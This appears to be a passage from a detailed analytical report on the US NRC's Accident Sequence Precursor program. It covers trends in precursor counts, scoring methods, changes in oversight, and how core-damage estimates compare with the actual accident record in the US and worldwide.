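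Portable pumps and generators reduced the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) about tenfold. US plants keep this equipment, known as FLEX, because of an order the NRC issued in March 2012 after Fukushima. Without FLEX, the CCDP would have been about 8 in 1,000, the highest for any US event since Davis-Besse lost its feedwater in 1985.

The crew never had to use the portable equipment, so Hunter assumed that its failure rates were three times those of permanent equipment. Early industry data suggested that portable generators failed to start three to ten times as often as permanent ones, and portable pumps at least eight times as often, so the multiplier may have been too low. The wind also slightly damaged the building where the equipment was stored. As at North Anna, the score did not include the chance of a stronger storm.

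Duane Arnold was one of only two important precursors in the decade. According to the NRC, the two made up about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74 precursors. Since the other scored between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, Duane Arnold must have contributed roughly 30 to 60 percent of that total.

The NRC then examined whether a similar storm would endanger eight other plants. In *Operating Experience Related to the Duane Arnold Energy Center Derecho Event* (2021), it concluded that the added risk at these plants was too low to justify immediate action but varied greatly between them. Plants were safer if crews could bypass a clogged strainer, cool the generators with water from another source, or use extra generators that did not need the same cooling water.

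## What the fall in US precursor counts shows

The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Analysts found 63 in 1985 alone. The NRC takes the fall as a sign that plants have become safer, but as the counts fell it also made several changes to how it selects and scores events.

### The counts since 1969

| Period | Precursors | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
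|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 169 | 0.4 |
| 1980–1981 | 58 | 0.4 |
| 1985 | 63 | 0.7 |
| 1986 | 34 | 0.4 |
| 1987 | 33 | 0.3 |
| 1997 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1998 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1999–2008 | 154 | 0.15 |
| 2009–2018 | 138 | 0.14 |
| 2015–2024 | 74 | 0.08 |

The 1986 figure comes from Minarick and colleagues, and the 1987 figure leaves out 30 events that scored below 1 in a million. The 1997 count comes from Travers's *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (1998), and the 1998 count comes from Belles, Cletcher and colleagues (2000). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) counted 292 precursors from 1999 to 2018, 138 of them in the second decade, which leaves 154 for the first. The program at first skipped 1982 and 1983, and operators received the NRC's *Draft 1982-83 Precursor Report* (1996) more than a decade after the events.

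The rate fell sharply between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, levelled off, then fell again in the 2010s. The count for 1997 was the lowest since 1970, but the average over the following ten years was three times as high. The NRC found no significant trend from 1993 into the early 2000s. The last two rows of the table both include 2015 to 2018, so the six years before 2015 must have had about 64 more precursors than the six years after 2018.

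### The most severe events

The number of severe precursors fell much faster than the total:

| Period | Important precursors (at least 1 in 10,000) | Significant precursors among them (at least 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1986 | 33 | 5 |
| 1999–2008 | 12 | 1 |
| 2009–2014 | 7 | 0 |
| 2015–2024 | 2 | 0 |

The NRC keeps a list of every significant precursor and its date. Excluding the Three Mile Island accident, the list has 41 entries for 1969 to 1979, 12 for the 1980s, three for the 1990s and one since. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, a tally by the Union of Concerned Scientists, has only 26 events above 1 in 1,000 between 1969 and 2005, fewer than half as many as the NRC's list.

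The last significant precursor was the corroded reactor head found at Davis-Besse in 2002. A significant precursor would normally count as an "abnormal occurrence", which the NRC must report to Congress, and no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for one in fiscal year 2025. US reactors had 12 significant precursors in roughly 900 reactor-years in the 1980s. At that rate, the roughly 2,300 reactor-years since Davis-Besse would have produced about 30 more, so chance cannot explain their absence.

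The 2020 windstorm at Duane Arnold scored 8 in 10,000, just below the 1 in 1,000 threshold that would have ended the run. It stayed below the threshold only because analysts gave credit for the plant's portable FLEX equipment.

### The ASP index

The NRC calculates the ASP index to measure the average risk per plant from all precursors in a year, rather than the number of precursors. Analysts add up the year's CCDPs and ΔCDPs and divide the total by the reactor-years of operation.

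The score for a long-lasting fault covers at most one year of exposure, but the index includes that score in the year of discovery and again in every earlier full year that the fault existed. In the NRC's example, staff discover a fault in June 2011 that dates from September 2007 and has a ΔCDP of 5 in a million. By this rule, the fault belongs in the index for 2008 through 2011, although the NRC's text lists only the last three years. With 100 reactors operating, the fault adds 5 in 100 million to each year's index.

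Unlike the score alone, the index therefore gives more weight to a ten-year fault than to a one-year fault. But each discovery also changes the figures for earlier years. If staff find a fault in 2030 that began in 2016, the index for 2017 onwards will rise. Recent values are therefore provisional and probably too low. Of the 90 degraded conditions that became precursors between 2009 and 2018, 23 had existed for at least ten years, and nine dated from the plant's construction.

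Old faults also account for much of the risk. From 1999 to 2018, 38 precursors that dated from construction accounted for about 26 percent of the total risk. Davis-Besse accounted for another 24 percent, and the remaining 253 precursors accounted for the other half.

The number of precursors mainly measures how often fairly minor things go wrong. In the decade to 2024, the two important precursors made up about 65 percent of the total risk. If half of the other 72 had never happened, the count would have fallen by almost half, but the total risk by only about 17 percent. If the storm had missed Duane Arnold, the count would have dropped by one and the total risk by 30 to 60 percent.

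### Changes in rules and models

A smaller number of reactors cannot explain the fall in precursors. The United States had nearly as many reactors operating in 2024 as in 1986, when there were more than three times as many precursors. Since 2009 the number of reactors has fallen by about a tenth, far too little to account for the latest drop.

Changes in reporting are a more serious possibility. Operators filed about 2,900 reports in 1986 and 165 in 2024, a fall of 94 percent. Precursors fell by 71 percent, from 34 to 10. If the missing reports had been a random sample, there would have been only about two precursors in 2024. The new rules must have removed mostly reports of trivial faults, although some single-train failures that operators no longer report could have qualified as precursors.

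The exclusion of uncomplicated shutdowns since 1988 probably mattered less than it seems, because Minarick and colleagues had already judged simple losses of feedwater too common to include in the 1986 list. The minimum score of 1 in a million had a larger effect, removing nearly half of the events of 1987. Removing the same share from 1986 would leave about 18 precursors, or 0.2 per reactor-year, which is still more than twice the rate for 2015 to 2024.

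Other changes have pushed the count in both directions:

| Change | Likely effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Minimum score of 1 in a million, starting with the events of 1987 | Lower |
| Higher thresholds for initiating events, from 1988 | Lower |
| Detailed plant models replace simplified calculations, from 1992 | Probably lower |
| Single-train failures get a closer look, from 2018 | Higher |
| Earthquakes included in the score of every degraded condition, from 2018 | Higher |
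| High winds included in all plant models, from 2020 | Higher |
| Portable FLEX equipment included in some analyses, by 2021 | Lower, because plants have more backup |

As late as 2013, the NRC's screening rules excluded any component failure that left a working backup, and any short loss of redundancy in a single system. In July 2018 the agency changed the rules to keep the first reviewers from discarding single-train failures too early. It also stopped examining losses of feedwater that the crew could have reversed, which were unlikely to qualify. The fall since 2018 is more convincing than the earlier one because the count stayed low even though the new rules and the added hazards should have raised it.

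The NRC thinks the counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, because analysts at the time usually discarded single failures. It also thinks the simplified calculations used until 1992 may have overstated the risk of some events. The early record may therefore omit some precursors and rate too many others as severe. If so, the number of precursors fell more than the published figures show, and the risk fell less.

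Overscoring is unlikely to explain the whole drop in severe events. The 33 important precursors of 1984 to 1986 occurred in about 250 reactor-years. At the rate of the past decade, 250 reactor-years would produce at most one important precursor. For overscoring to explain the whole drop, analysts in the 1980s would have had to score nearly all 33 events too high.

### Better plants and better luck

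Direct evidence also indicates that equipment improved. Minarick and colleagues compared the more serious events of 1984 to 1986 with those of 1969 to 1981. Backup feedwater in pressurized water reactors and the combined high-pressure injection systems in boiling water reactors had become more reliable, and their failure rates now agreed with those in PRAs. Complicated failures of electric power and instruments, like the one at Rancho Seco, had become much rarer, and most of the serious events were of kinds that PRAs already covered.

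Backup feedwater continued to improve. The NRC found that precursors involving that system declined significantly between 1984 and 1997, and there were none in 1997 or 1998. This is good evidence because it concerns one system whose failures in the 1970s contributed heavily to the estimated accident rate.

It is harder to tell which policies caused the fall. Several plausible causes came close together: the changes ordered after Three Mile Island, a rule requiring plants to cope with a total loss of alternating-current power, a campaign to reduce unplanned shutdowns, and a rule on maintenance. They overlapped so much that their effects cannot be separated in the yearly counts.

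Luck also contributed to the later decline. The NRC reported a statistically significant fall in precursors between 2009 and 2018. If the underlying rate had not changed, the probability of a trend at least this strong would have been 0.2% (p = 0.002). But 17 of that decade's 26 precursors from losses of outside power occurred between 2011 and 2013. Natural events caused half of the 26, with two tornadoes producing five precursors and the Virginia earthquake producing two.

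The NRC's test assumes that precursors occur independently, but one tornado that cuts off three reactors at the same plant from the grid counts as three precursors. The evidence for a trend was therefore weaker than a p-value of 0.002 implies. A few years of bad weather early in a decade can also make a later fall in precursors look like a safety improvement.

### What a consistent series would need

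Nobody can correct the series by multiplying the old counts by a single factor, because the changes affected different kinds of events. A consistent series would need:

- one set of screening rules and one minimum score for every year
- the same kinds of faults reported throughout, including single-train failures
- old events rescored with modern methods, using models of the plants as they were at the time
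- a separate count of underlying causes, so that one storm or faulty part does not count once per reactor
- repeated updates for earlier years as staff discover old faults

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a dashboard where anyone can sort all the precursors by year, score, plant and type of event. This makes it easy to apply one minimum score to the whole record, but it doesn't help recover events that earlier analysts discarded. The scores also come from different methods. For example, the NRC's list of significant precursors still gives the Browns Ferry fire a score of 0.4, the rounded Oak Ridge figure from 1982.

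Rescoring every event would take a lot of work, and some of the old reports contain too little information to do it. An easier check would be to track a few kinds of serious event that operators have always had to report, such as a complete loss of outside power while the reactor is running. Analysts wouldn't need a risk model to see whether those events had become rarer, but they would still need one to determine whether plants had become better at coping with them.

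### Reading a flat trend

For 2015 to 2024, the NRC found no significant trend in the rate of all precursors (p = 0.6), the rate of important precursors (p = 0.6) or the ASP index (p = 0.7). The only significant change was a decrease in precursors at boiling water reactors (p = 0.05). With nine groups of precursors to test, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The agency concluded that the absence of any significant increase "indicates" that operators manage risk effectively and that its own oversight works. In its report on 2018, it had drawn the same conclusion from falling trends. A flat trend is better when the count is already low. But if both a fall and a flat trend count as success, only a significant increase could count against the agency's programs, and an increase is hard to detect in these data. With an average of 7.4 precursors a year, the true rate would have to almost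 triple over the decade before a standard test had an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

For important precursors the test is even less useful, because there were only two. The NRC found no significant adverse trend in the industry through fiscal year 2002, the year staff found the cavity at Davis-Besse. A trend test can show that many plants are getting worse, but it is not designed to find a single plant with a serious problem.

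Diesel generator failures are the clearest sign of possible deterioration. They were involved in 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, matching the three-year record set in 1990 to 1992. Fewer reactors were operating in the recent period, so the rate per reactor was nearly a fifth higher. However, the trend over the whole decade is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and the 16 precursors came from at most 14 separate faults, because single failures at Sequoyah and Susquehanna each counted for two reactors. The closer scrutiny of single-train failures since 2018 may also have added some precursors. The failures still matter because diesels are often the main protection after a loss of outside power, which was the initiating event in both of the decade's important precursors.

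Critics of the NRC, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, judge individual events more severely. The group has called events "near misses" when they led the agency to send a special inspection team. In one such event, on December 9, 2017, a transformer failed at the Clinton plant in Illinois and cut off compressed air to equipment inside the containment building. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC quickly estimated a CCDP between 4 and 9 in a million and sent a team.

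The inspectors identified two failings and rated both Green, the lowest level. One was that the operator had not prevented a repeat of a transformer failure from four years earlier. The precursor analysts later calculated a CCDP of 8 in a million. At that probability, "near miss" overstates the danger. But the Green rating for a repeated failure could make the plant's management look better than it was, and the CCDP does not measure management.

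The critics have a stronger argument about hidden faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that 11 of the precursors in fiscal year 2013 were degraded conditions that no event had exposed. The group's older report, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, tabulated safety problems caused by errors in design, construction, installation and fabrication. The NRC's own figures support this concern. Of the 90 degraded conditions from 2009 to 2018, design deficiencies caused 27 and ineffective programs for correcting known problems caused 21. Finding and fixing a fault makes a plant safer, but each discovery is also evidence that plants can run for years with faults nobody knows about.

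The record supports the NRC's claim that severe events are much rarer than in the 1980s. It is much weaker evidence that current oversight is the reason, or that the risk has stayed low since 2015. The agency says precursor data should be only one input to a judgement about safety trends.

### Inspections and the revision of oversight

Inspection findings provided the scores for about 51 percent of the precursors from 2015 to 2024, down from 69 percent in the decade to 2016. A change in how inspectors work could therefore alter the count even if nothing changed at the plants.

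The NRC has begun to revise its Reactor Oversight Process, the system of inspections and ratings that produces these findings. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, required the agency to look for ways to make oversight more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise the process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". According to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, staff sent their recommendations to the commissioners on June 5, 2025, with the stated aim of spending less time on minor matters and more on those that affect safety most. The recommendations were still awaiting approval at the end of September.

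Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 relied on inspection findings for their scores, but operators had filed event reports for seven of those eight. If inspectors had not rated those seven, precursor analysts could still have found them and calculated the risk. The eighth, an unreliable diesel generator at Waterford, had no event report and might have gone unnoticed. On this evidence, cutting inspections would probably give the analysts more work before it removed many precursors from the list.

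This estimate could be too optimistic, because inspectors' questions sometimes lead operators to find and report a fault. The faults that inspectors are most likely to find themselves are also often old ones, such as the inadequate flood protection at Fort Calhoun. Such a fault may stay hidden until a flood or a broken pipe exposes it.

Two other changes could affect the list more directly. In May 2025 the NRC made it easier for inspectors to drop an issue that appears to pose very low risk when it is unclear whether the operator broke a requirement. This saves time if the first impression of the risk is right, but it can be wrong, as it was at Davis-Besse, where the early traces of boric acid and rust seemed minor.

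By September 2025 the agency had also allowed 65 reactors to extend some repair deadlines to as much as 30 days if a calculation shows that the risk is low. Precursor analysts can reject faults that lasted less time than a plant's repair deadline allows. If they apply the extended deadlines, they could reject some faults at the first review that would once have needed a risk calculation.

Inspection was already under strain in 2025. In its *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the NRC gave itself a red mark on completing that year's baseline inspections and blamed the government shutdown. The NRC's quarterly figures show that it hired 117 people in fiscal year 2025 while 290 left. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of the 95 reactors under oversight were still in the top performance category.

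The precursor program continues, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. If inspectors spend fewer hours at plants in future, a lower precursor count could mean either that there were fewer faults or that people found fewer of them. To help readers tell which, the NRC could publish the count with the inspection hours and the number of faults that inspectors found before the operator did.

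## Precursor estimates compared with the meltdowns that occurred

No commercial US reactor has had a core-damage accident since Three Mile Island, so the operating record can be used to test the estimates analysts made around 1980. American reactors ran for about 900 reactor-years in the 1980s and have added about 100 a year since, for a total of roughly 4,600 from the start of 1980 to late 2026.

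### The American record since 1980

Multiplying an estimated frequency by 4,600 gives n, the number of accidents that the estimate implies for the period. If accidents occur independently, the Poisson formula puts the chance of none at e⁻ⁿ:

| Estimate | Per 1,000 reactor-years | Accidents implied since 1980 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge 1982, upper end | 4.5 | 21 | 1 in a billion |
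| Oak Ridge 1982, lower end | 1.7 | 7.8 | 1 in 2,500 |
| INPO's assumptions, as the NRC recalculated them | 0.76 | 3.5 | 3% |
| Average of PRAs published by 1983 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 25% |
| Precursors of 1980–81, final estimate | 0.16 | 0.7 | 48% |
| WASH-1400 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 79% |
| Sum of precursor scores, 1999–2018 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 95% |

The 1982 range is a very poor forecast, but Minarick and Kukielka applied it only to 1969–1979 and did not intend it as one. They expected changes since Three Mile Island to reduce the figure considerably. In particular, crews could now use high-pressure injection to cool the core if backup feedwater failed, and pressurized water reactors could run at least one backup feedwater pump without alternating-current power.

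The record therefore shows only that the rate estimated in 1982 has not applied since 1980. Either reactors became safer or the estimate was too high from the start. With no accidents in 4,600 reactor-years, the 95 percent upper bound on the average frequency is 3.0 / 4,600, or about 0.65 per 1,000 reactor-years. Unless the country was very lucky, the true rate since 1980 was well below even the lower end of the 1982 range.

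A drop of that size is believable. If the NRC's new requirements removed about 85 percent of the risk, as the agency expected in 1982, the lower end of the range falls to 1.2 expected accidents, with a 31 percent chance of none. The upper end falls to about three, with a 4 percent chance of none, but double counting had probably inflated that figure.

The record provides very little evidence for choosing between estimates below the upper bound. It fits the 1980–81 precursor estimate almost as well as it fits the WASH-1400 estimate, which is a third as large. US reactors would have to run for about another 150 years without an accident to rule out the 1980–81 estimate at 95 percent confidence. Frank von Hippel's complaint that experience alone could not confirm very low frequencies still holds. The upper bound is now about one-fifteenth of the one available to the Lewis committee, but it is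 still thirteen times the WASH-1400 figure.

Starting the count in 1980 also makes the reactors look safer, because it leaves out the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NUREG-2201 (2016), the NRC's answers to frequently asked questions about risk assessment, counts one core-damage accident in about 3,840 US reactor-years and from this estimates a frequency of about 0.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, with a 90 percent range from 0.01 to 0.8. Adding the operating time since then lowers the estimate to about 0.2.

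This longer record is more consistent with WASH-1400's 1975 core-melt estimate than the one available in 1982. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one accident was only 2 percent by the end of 1979 but 22 percent by late 2026. One accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years is no longer strong evidence against the estimate, though it does not confirm it either.

The NRC objects to all such calculations because they treat different plants in different decades as identical. Differences between plants matter less than changes over time, because the Poisson formula still works for the total number of accidents in a mixed fleet as long as the accidents are independent. Changes over time matter more because an average over 46 years does not accurately describe the plants of either 1980 or 2026.

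### What later precursor scores imply

The last row of the table comes from figures the NRC published for other purposes. Davis-Besse's score of 6 in 1,000 made up about 24 percent of the risk from all precursors between 1999 and 2018, so the scores for those twenty years total about 0.025. Dividing by about 2,000 reactor-years gives 0.012 per 1,000 reactor-years.

The total for 2015–2024 is lower still. In the NRC's annual report for 2024, two important precursors made up about 65 percent of it. One scored 8 in 10,000 and the other between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so all 74 scores must add up to between about 0.0014 and 0.0028. Over some 950 reactor-years, that is 1.5 to 3 accidents per million reactor-years.

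In 1982 the precursor estimate was far above the figures from PRAs. It is now far below them: NUREG-2201 gives an average of about 50 per million for recent PRAs. This reversal is not good evidence that the PRAs are too pessimistic, because precursor sums over a decade or two usually miss the rare, severe events that dominate the long-run risk, even when degraded conditions are included. The absence of accidents doesn't show which figure is right, since zero is the most likely result under either.

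### The 45 percent chance of a core melt

A much more alarming forecast circulated in the mid-1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, an opinion article of May 11, 1986, cited safety analyses of several plants that indicated about a 45 percent chance of a core meltdown at one of the country's 100 plants within 20 years. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the Commission had put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50.

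The accident frequency behind the 45 percent forecast was not especially high. One hundred reactors running for 20 years accumulate 2,000 reactor-years. At 0.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁶, or 45 percent. The forecast very probably came from this rate, which is the PRA average that Minogue took from a memo NRC staff sent the commissioners in January 1983.

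No core melt occurred in the twenty years. The forecast included a 55 percent chance of that outcome, so the result is little evidence against it. A core melt would also not necessarily have caused a public disaster. When a correspondent asked the NRC's chairman in August 1985 to explain the agency's probabilities, the NRC replied that even one short-term death was less likely than a core melt. Five years later, the agency advised "considerable caution" in relying on averages from its 1985 estimates.

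Critics had a reason for thinking the average too low. Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues (1989), in *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a study for Greenpeace, pointed out that operators often fixed the worst problems while analysts were still working on a PRA. The published result then described the repaired plant. Anyone who applied it to plants without a PRA would be assuming that their operators had found and fixed similar problems. For a few plants, both figures were available:

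| Plant and risk | Before changes, per 1,000 reactor-years | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2, all causes studied | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Indian Point 3, all causes studied | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Calvert Cliffs, internal events | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Oconee 3, turbine-building floods | 6.4 | 0.088 |

At Oconee, a burst in the cooling-water system could have drained a lake into the turbine building, with no way to stop the flow. A reactor that ran for ten years in that condition would have had about a 6 percent chance of core damage from this hazard alone. These plants are too few to show how far off the national average was, and analysts may have studied some of them because people already suspected problems. But the examples show how a fleet could be more dangerous than its published PRAs indicated, and then become safer as more plants completed PRAs.

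Average core-damage estimates from probabilistic risk assessments have fallen since the mid-1990s. Studies from that period that included fires, earthquakes and other hazards implied about a 10 percent chance per decade of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States. NUREG-2201 puts the figure at about 5 percent, using more recent estimates for 61 reactors. It attributes the drop partly to better plants and partly to changes in the models. The new average equals the WASH-1400 figure, but the NRC calls the match largely coincidental because WASH-1400 did not quantify the core-damage risk from earthquakes, fires and floods.

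Some of the differences between PRAs clearly come from the analysts. Lochbaum (2000), in *Failing the Grade*, compared plants with nearly identical designs. Some events at Callaway in Missouri were estimated to be 10 to 20 times as likely to damage the core as the same events at its twin, Wolf Creek in Kansas. Watts Bar in Tennessee was first estimated to be about 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant, Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after recalculation. Operating experience cannot show which estimate was right, because even 60 years without core damage at a reactor would rule out only frequencies above about 50 per 1,000 reactor-years, a thousand times the PRA average.

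### Counting the world's accidents

Worldwide there are more accidents to count, but also more disagreement about which ones belong in the count. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the industry's trade body, lists only two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, in over 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. Three Mile Island is missing because it released little radioactivity. Using 20,000 reactor-years throughout, the frequency varies more than fivefold with the list:

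| Accidents counted | Number | Per 1,000 reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl; Fukushima as one | 2 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| The same, plus Three Mile Island | 3 | 0.15 | 6,700 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| The same, plus Fermi 1 | 6 | 0.30 | 3,300 |
| The same, plus five other early or smaller accidents | 11 | 0.55 | 1,800 |

Fermi 1 was an experimental breeder reactor in Michigan. The longest list also includes the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, Chapelcross 2 in Scotland, two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The physicist Thomas Cochran used all 11 events on that list in 2011, then dropped the five most questionable in 2012, which halved the estimate.

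Fukushima should count as three events when estimating core damage frequency, which is an average per reactor, but as one when estimating how often nuclear disasters occur worldwide. The same tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they provide little more statistical evidence than one would. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

Whether the world record contradicts the PRAs depends on whether the meltdowns count as three accidents or five independent ones. If every reactor had the recent US average of 0.05 per 1,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents by now would be one. The chance of three or more would be 8 percent, which is suggestive but not decisive, and the chance of five or more independent accidents would be 0.4 percent. A frequency of 0.01 per 1,000 reactor-years fits the record much worse, since the chance of even three or more accidents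 would be about 0.1 percent.

After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency set a target of less than 0.1 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for existing plants. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.44 per 1,000, so the record cannot show whether the world's plants have met the target on average.

Counting accidents at early military reactors can also distort the meltdown rate. IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, once gave a rate of one meltdown per 4,600 reactor-years, counting Windscale, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Windscale was a military reactor that made plutonium, but the 14,000 reactor-years in the calculation came from civil power reactors. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, cites a count of about 20 core melts in military and commercial reactors since the early 1950s.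 Dividing that count by commercial operating time alone would greatly overstate the risk, so a fair calculation would also need to include the operating time of all the military reactors.

### Estimates published after Fukushima

Fukushima prompted several researchers to calculate accident rates directly from the record. NUREG-2201 collects some of the results:

| Author and year | Group of reactors | Per 1,000 reactor-years |
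|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | All power reactors | 0.8 |
| Cochran, 2011 | Boiling water reactors with two older types of containment | 2 |
| Cochran, 2012 | All power reactors | 0.4 |
| Gallucci, 2012 | US reactors at inland sites | 0.1 |
| Gallucci, 2012 | The world's reactors at coastal sites | 0.3 |
| Kaiser, 2012 | All power reactors | 0.2 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | All power reactors | 0.2 |

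Of these researchers, only Gallucci also used the NRC's precursor scores. The coastal and inland groups, like Cochran's group of boiling water reactors, are open to the objection that anyone who defines a group by features of the latest accident will find a high accident rate in it. The NRC adds that plants within such a group differ greatly. For American boiling water reactors alone, PRA estimates of core-damage frequency range from 0.004 to 0.08 per 1,000 reactor-years.

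The timing of the estimates also biases them. Someone who waits for a third accident and then divides three by the operating time so far will get a rate that is 50 percent too high on average, even if the true rate never changes. Lelieveld and colleagues made some allowance for this kind of problem by lowering their direct result of 0.3, which they judged too high, to 0.2.

Since these estimates were made, the world's reactors have run for about another 5,000 reactor-years without core damage. Cochran's 2011 estimate for all power reactors implied an average of four more accidents in that time, with a 2 percent chance of none. The 2012 version implied two, with a 14 percent chance of none. Kaiser's and Lelieveld's figures implied one, with a 37 percent chance of none, so they remain quite plausible.

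Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting reached a similar result in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2016. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could occur within a decade. At that rate, about 1.3 core melts would be expected in the 5,000 reactor-years since then, with a 26 percent chance of none, and none has occurred. They also tested whether the industry had learned from past accidents and found little or no effect. With so few core melts, however, such a test could easily miss even a large improvement.

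In 2014 Minh Ha-Duong and Venance Journé calculated accident frequencies for periods of five calendar years. They found a frequency of 14 percent for accidents at the top level of the seven-level international scale and 67 percent for accidents at level 4 or above, so the result depends heavily on the definition of an accident. Using calendar periods also ignores growth in the number of reactors worldwide, and a historical average gives full weight to the early decades, when reactors were less regulated.

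Suvrat Raju used Bayesian methods in 2016 to argue that the accident record rules out the industry's PRA results with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied between countries and over time. His conclusion is sound for claims that past reactors had accident frequencies of 0.01 per 1,000 reactor-years or less, but less secure for the US average, which is five times higher. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes manufacturers' figures of roughly one core-damage accident in 1.6 to 2 million reactor-years for two of the newest designs, the EPR and the AP1000. Those figures cannot be tested directly against experience, because the two designs have run for fewer than 100 reactor-years altogether.

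Because there have been few meltdowns, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette studied every nuclear event that cost at least $20 million. They found that such events had become less frequent, especially after Chernobyl, but that the largest ones were extremely costly. They estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. According to WISE International, they believe that statistical studies have almost always found PRAs to understate the risk. The larger sample gives a clearer trend, but an expensive event may not have brought a reactor near core damage, so the trend does not translate directly into a core damage frequency.

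The NRC makes little use of any of these estimates. During the licence renewal of Davis-Besse, a member of the public argued that the core damage frequency should come from worldwide accident statistics. The agency replied in 2015 that this would ignore differences in design, procedures and regulation, and the lessons of past accidents. That is a good reason to use a PRA when deciding what to change at one plant, but a weaker reason to dismiss the statistics as a check on PRAs in general. NUREG-2201 accepts that a large gap between PRA results and the statistics should prompt analysts to examine their methods.

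### Warnings before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

A frequency estimate can be roughly right without helping anyone prevent the next accident. The clearest warnings before Fukushima came from geology, but Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both had precursors at operating reactors of similar design.

On September 24, 1977, Davis-Besse, a new plant running at about 9 percent of full power, lost feedwater to a steam generator, and a relief valve opened and stuck. When the operators saw the water-level gauge rise, they shut off emergency injection, just as the crew at Three Mile Island would cut it back 18 months later. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed another valve in the same line. The core was not damaged because it had so little decay heat.

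Both plants had reactors from Babcock & Wilcox. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company had still not sent operators new instructions when the Three Mile Island accident began.

The precursor program did not exist in 1977, and the score it later gave the event suggests that a score alone would not have raised much alarm. Minogue's list of the 52 significant precursors ranks a loss-of-coolant accident on that date 44th, with a score close to the 1 in 1,000 minimum. This is probably the event that INPO moved from 44th place almost to the top. An analyst in 1978 would have had the same sketchy plant report as Oak Ridge, and so would also have missed the importance of the operators' mistake. Dunn saw the danger by asking what that mistake would have done at full power, without calculating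 any probability.

The right warning is easier to pick out after the accident. The list contains 51 events besides Three Mile Island, and a regulator in 1978 would have had to choose among most of them. The closed feedwater valves, the fuses that nobody had installed and the clogged strainers all looked as if they could lead to an accident. No US plant has since had a core-damage accident of any of these kinds, perhaps because operators fixed the faults.

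Chernobyl had a precursor at Leningrad Unit 1, a reactor of the same Soviet design, the RBMK. On November 30, 1975, as operators raised its power again after an unplanned shutdown, the reaction surged in one part of the core, overheating the fuel and bursting a channel. The accident showed that an RBMK could become very hard to control at low power with most of its control rods withdrawn. The Chernobyl crew put their reactor into a similar state before the explosion in 1986.

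The Leningrad event would have been hard to score with the American method. The method's standard event trees followed losses of cooling, but this was a runaway reaction, and estimating how much further the surge could have gone would have required a model of the reactor's physics. Operators, though, needed to know only that the reactor was dangerous in that state and that they should avoid that state. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers concluded in 1992 that the Leningrad accident had led to only limited changes in RBMK design and practice, and that the staff at Chernobyl had not known its nature or causes.

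The same secrecy affects the statistics. None of the accident lists in the tables above includes Leningrad, although Cochran's longer list includes accidents that melted fuel in only one or two channels.

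## Precursor scoring in other countries and industries

Several other countries score reactor events much as the NRC does, but few turn the scores into an accident frequency. Other industries have had to change the method more because they have often lacked a model for calculating what could have happened next.

### Nuclear programs in Europe

A guide from ETSON, a network of European technical safety organisations, uses the CCDP and the ΔCDP, the same two measures as the NRC. According to *Recent PSA developments and use of PSA applications in Belgium* (Claus, Delvax and colleagues, 2024), Belgium requires real events at its plants to be assessed in this way, with a risk model, but the operator does not base decisions on the models alone.

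The Belgian reactor models include fires and floods that start inside the plant, which most of the NRC's models still lack, but in 2024 the operator had not yet developed models for earthquakes and other external hazards. A fault that mattered mainly in an earthquake could therefore score lower in Belgium than in the United States. Belgium had only seven reactors, which would produce 70 reactor-years in a decade, too few to estimate a useful national accident frequency.

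The expert organisations GRS in Germany and IRSN in France have analysed precursors for many years. Their programs are known mainly for assessing individual events, not for publishing a national accident frequency. Wheatley and colleagues note that analysts commonly combine scores to estimate the current accident frequency or to produce a safety index, but that methods and aims differ too much for easy comparison between countries.

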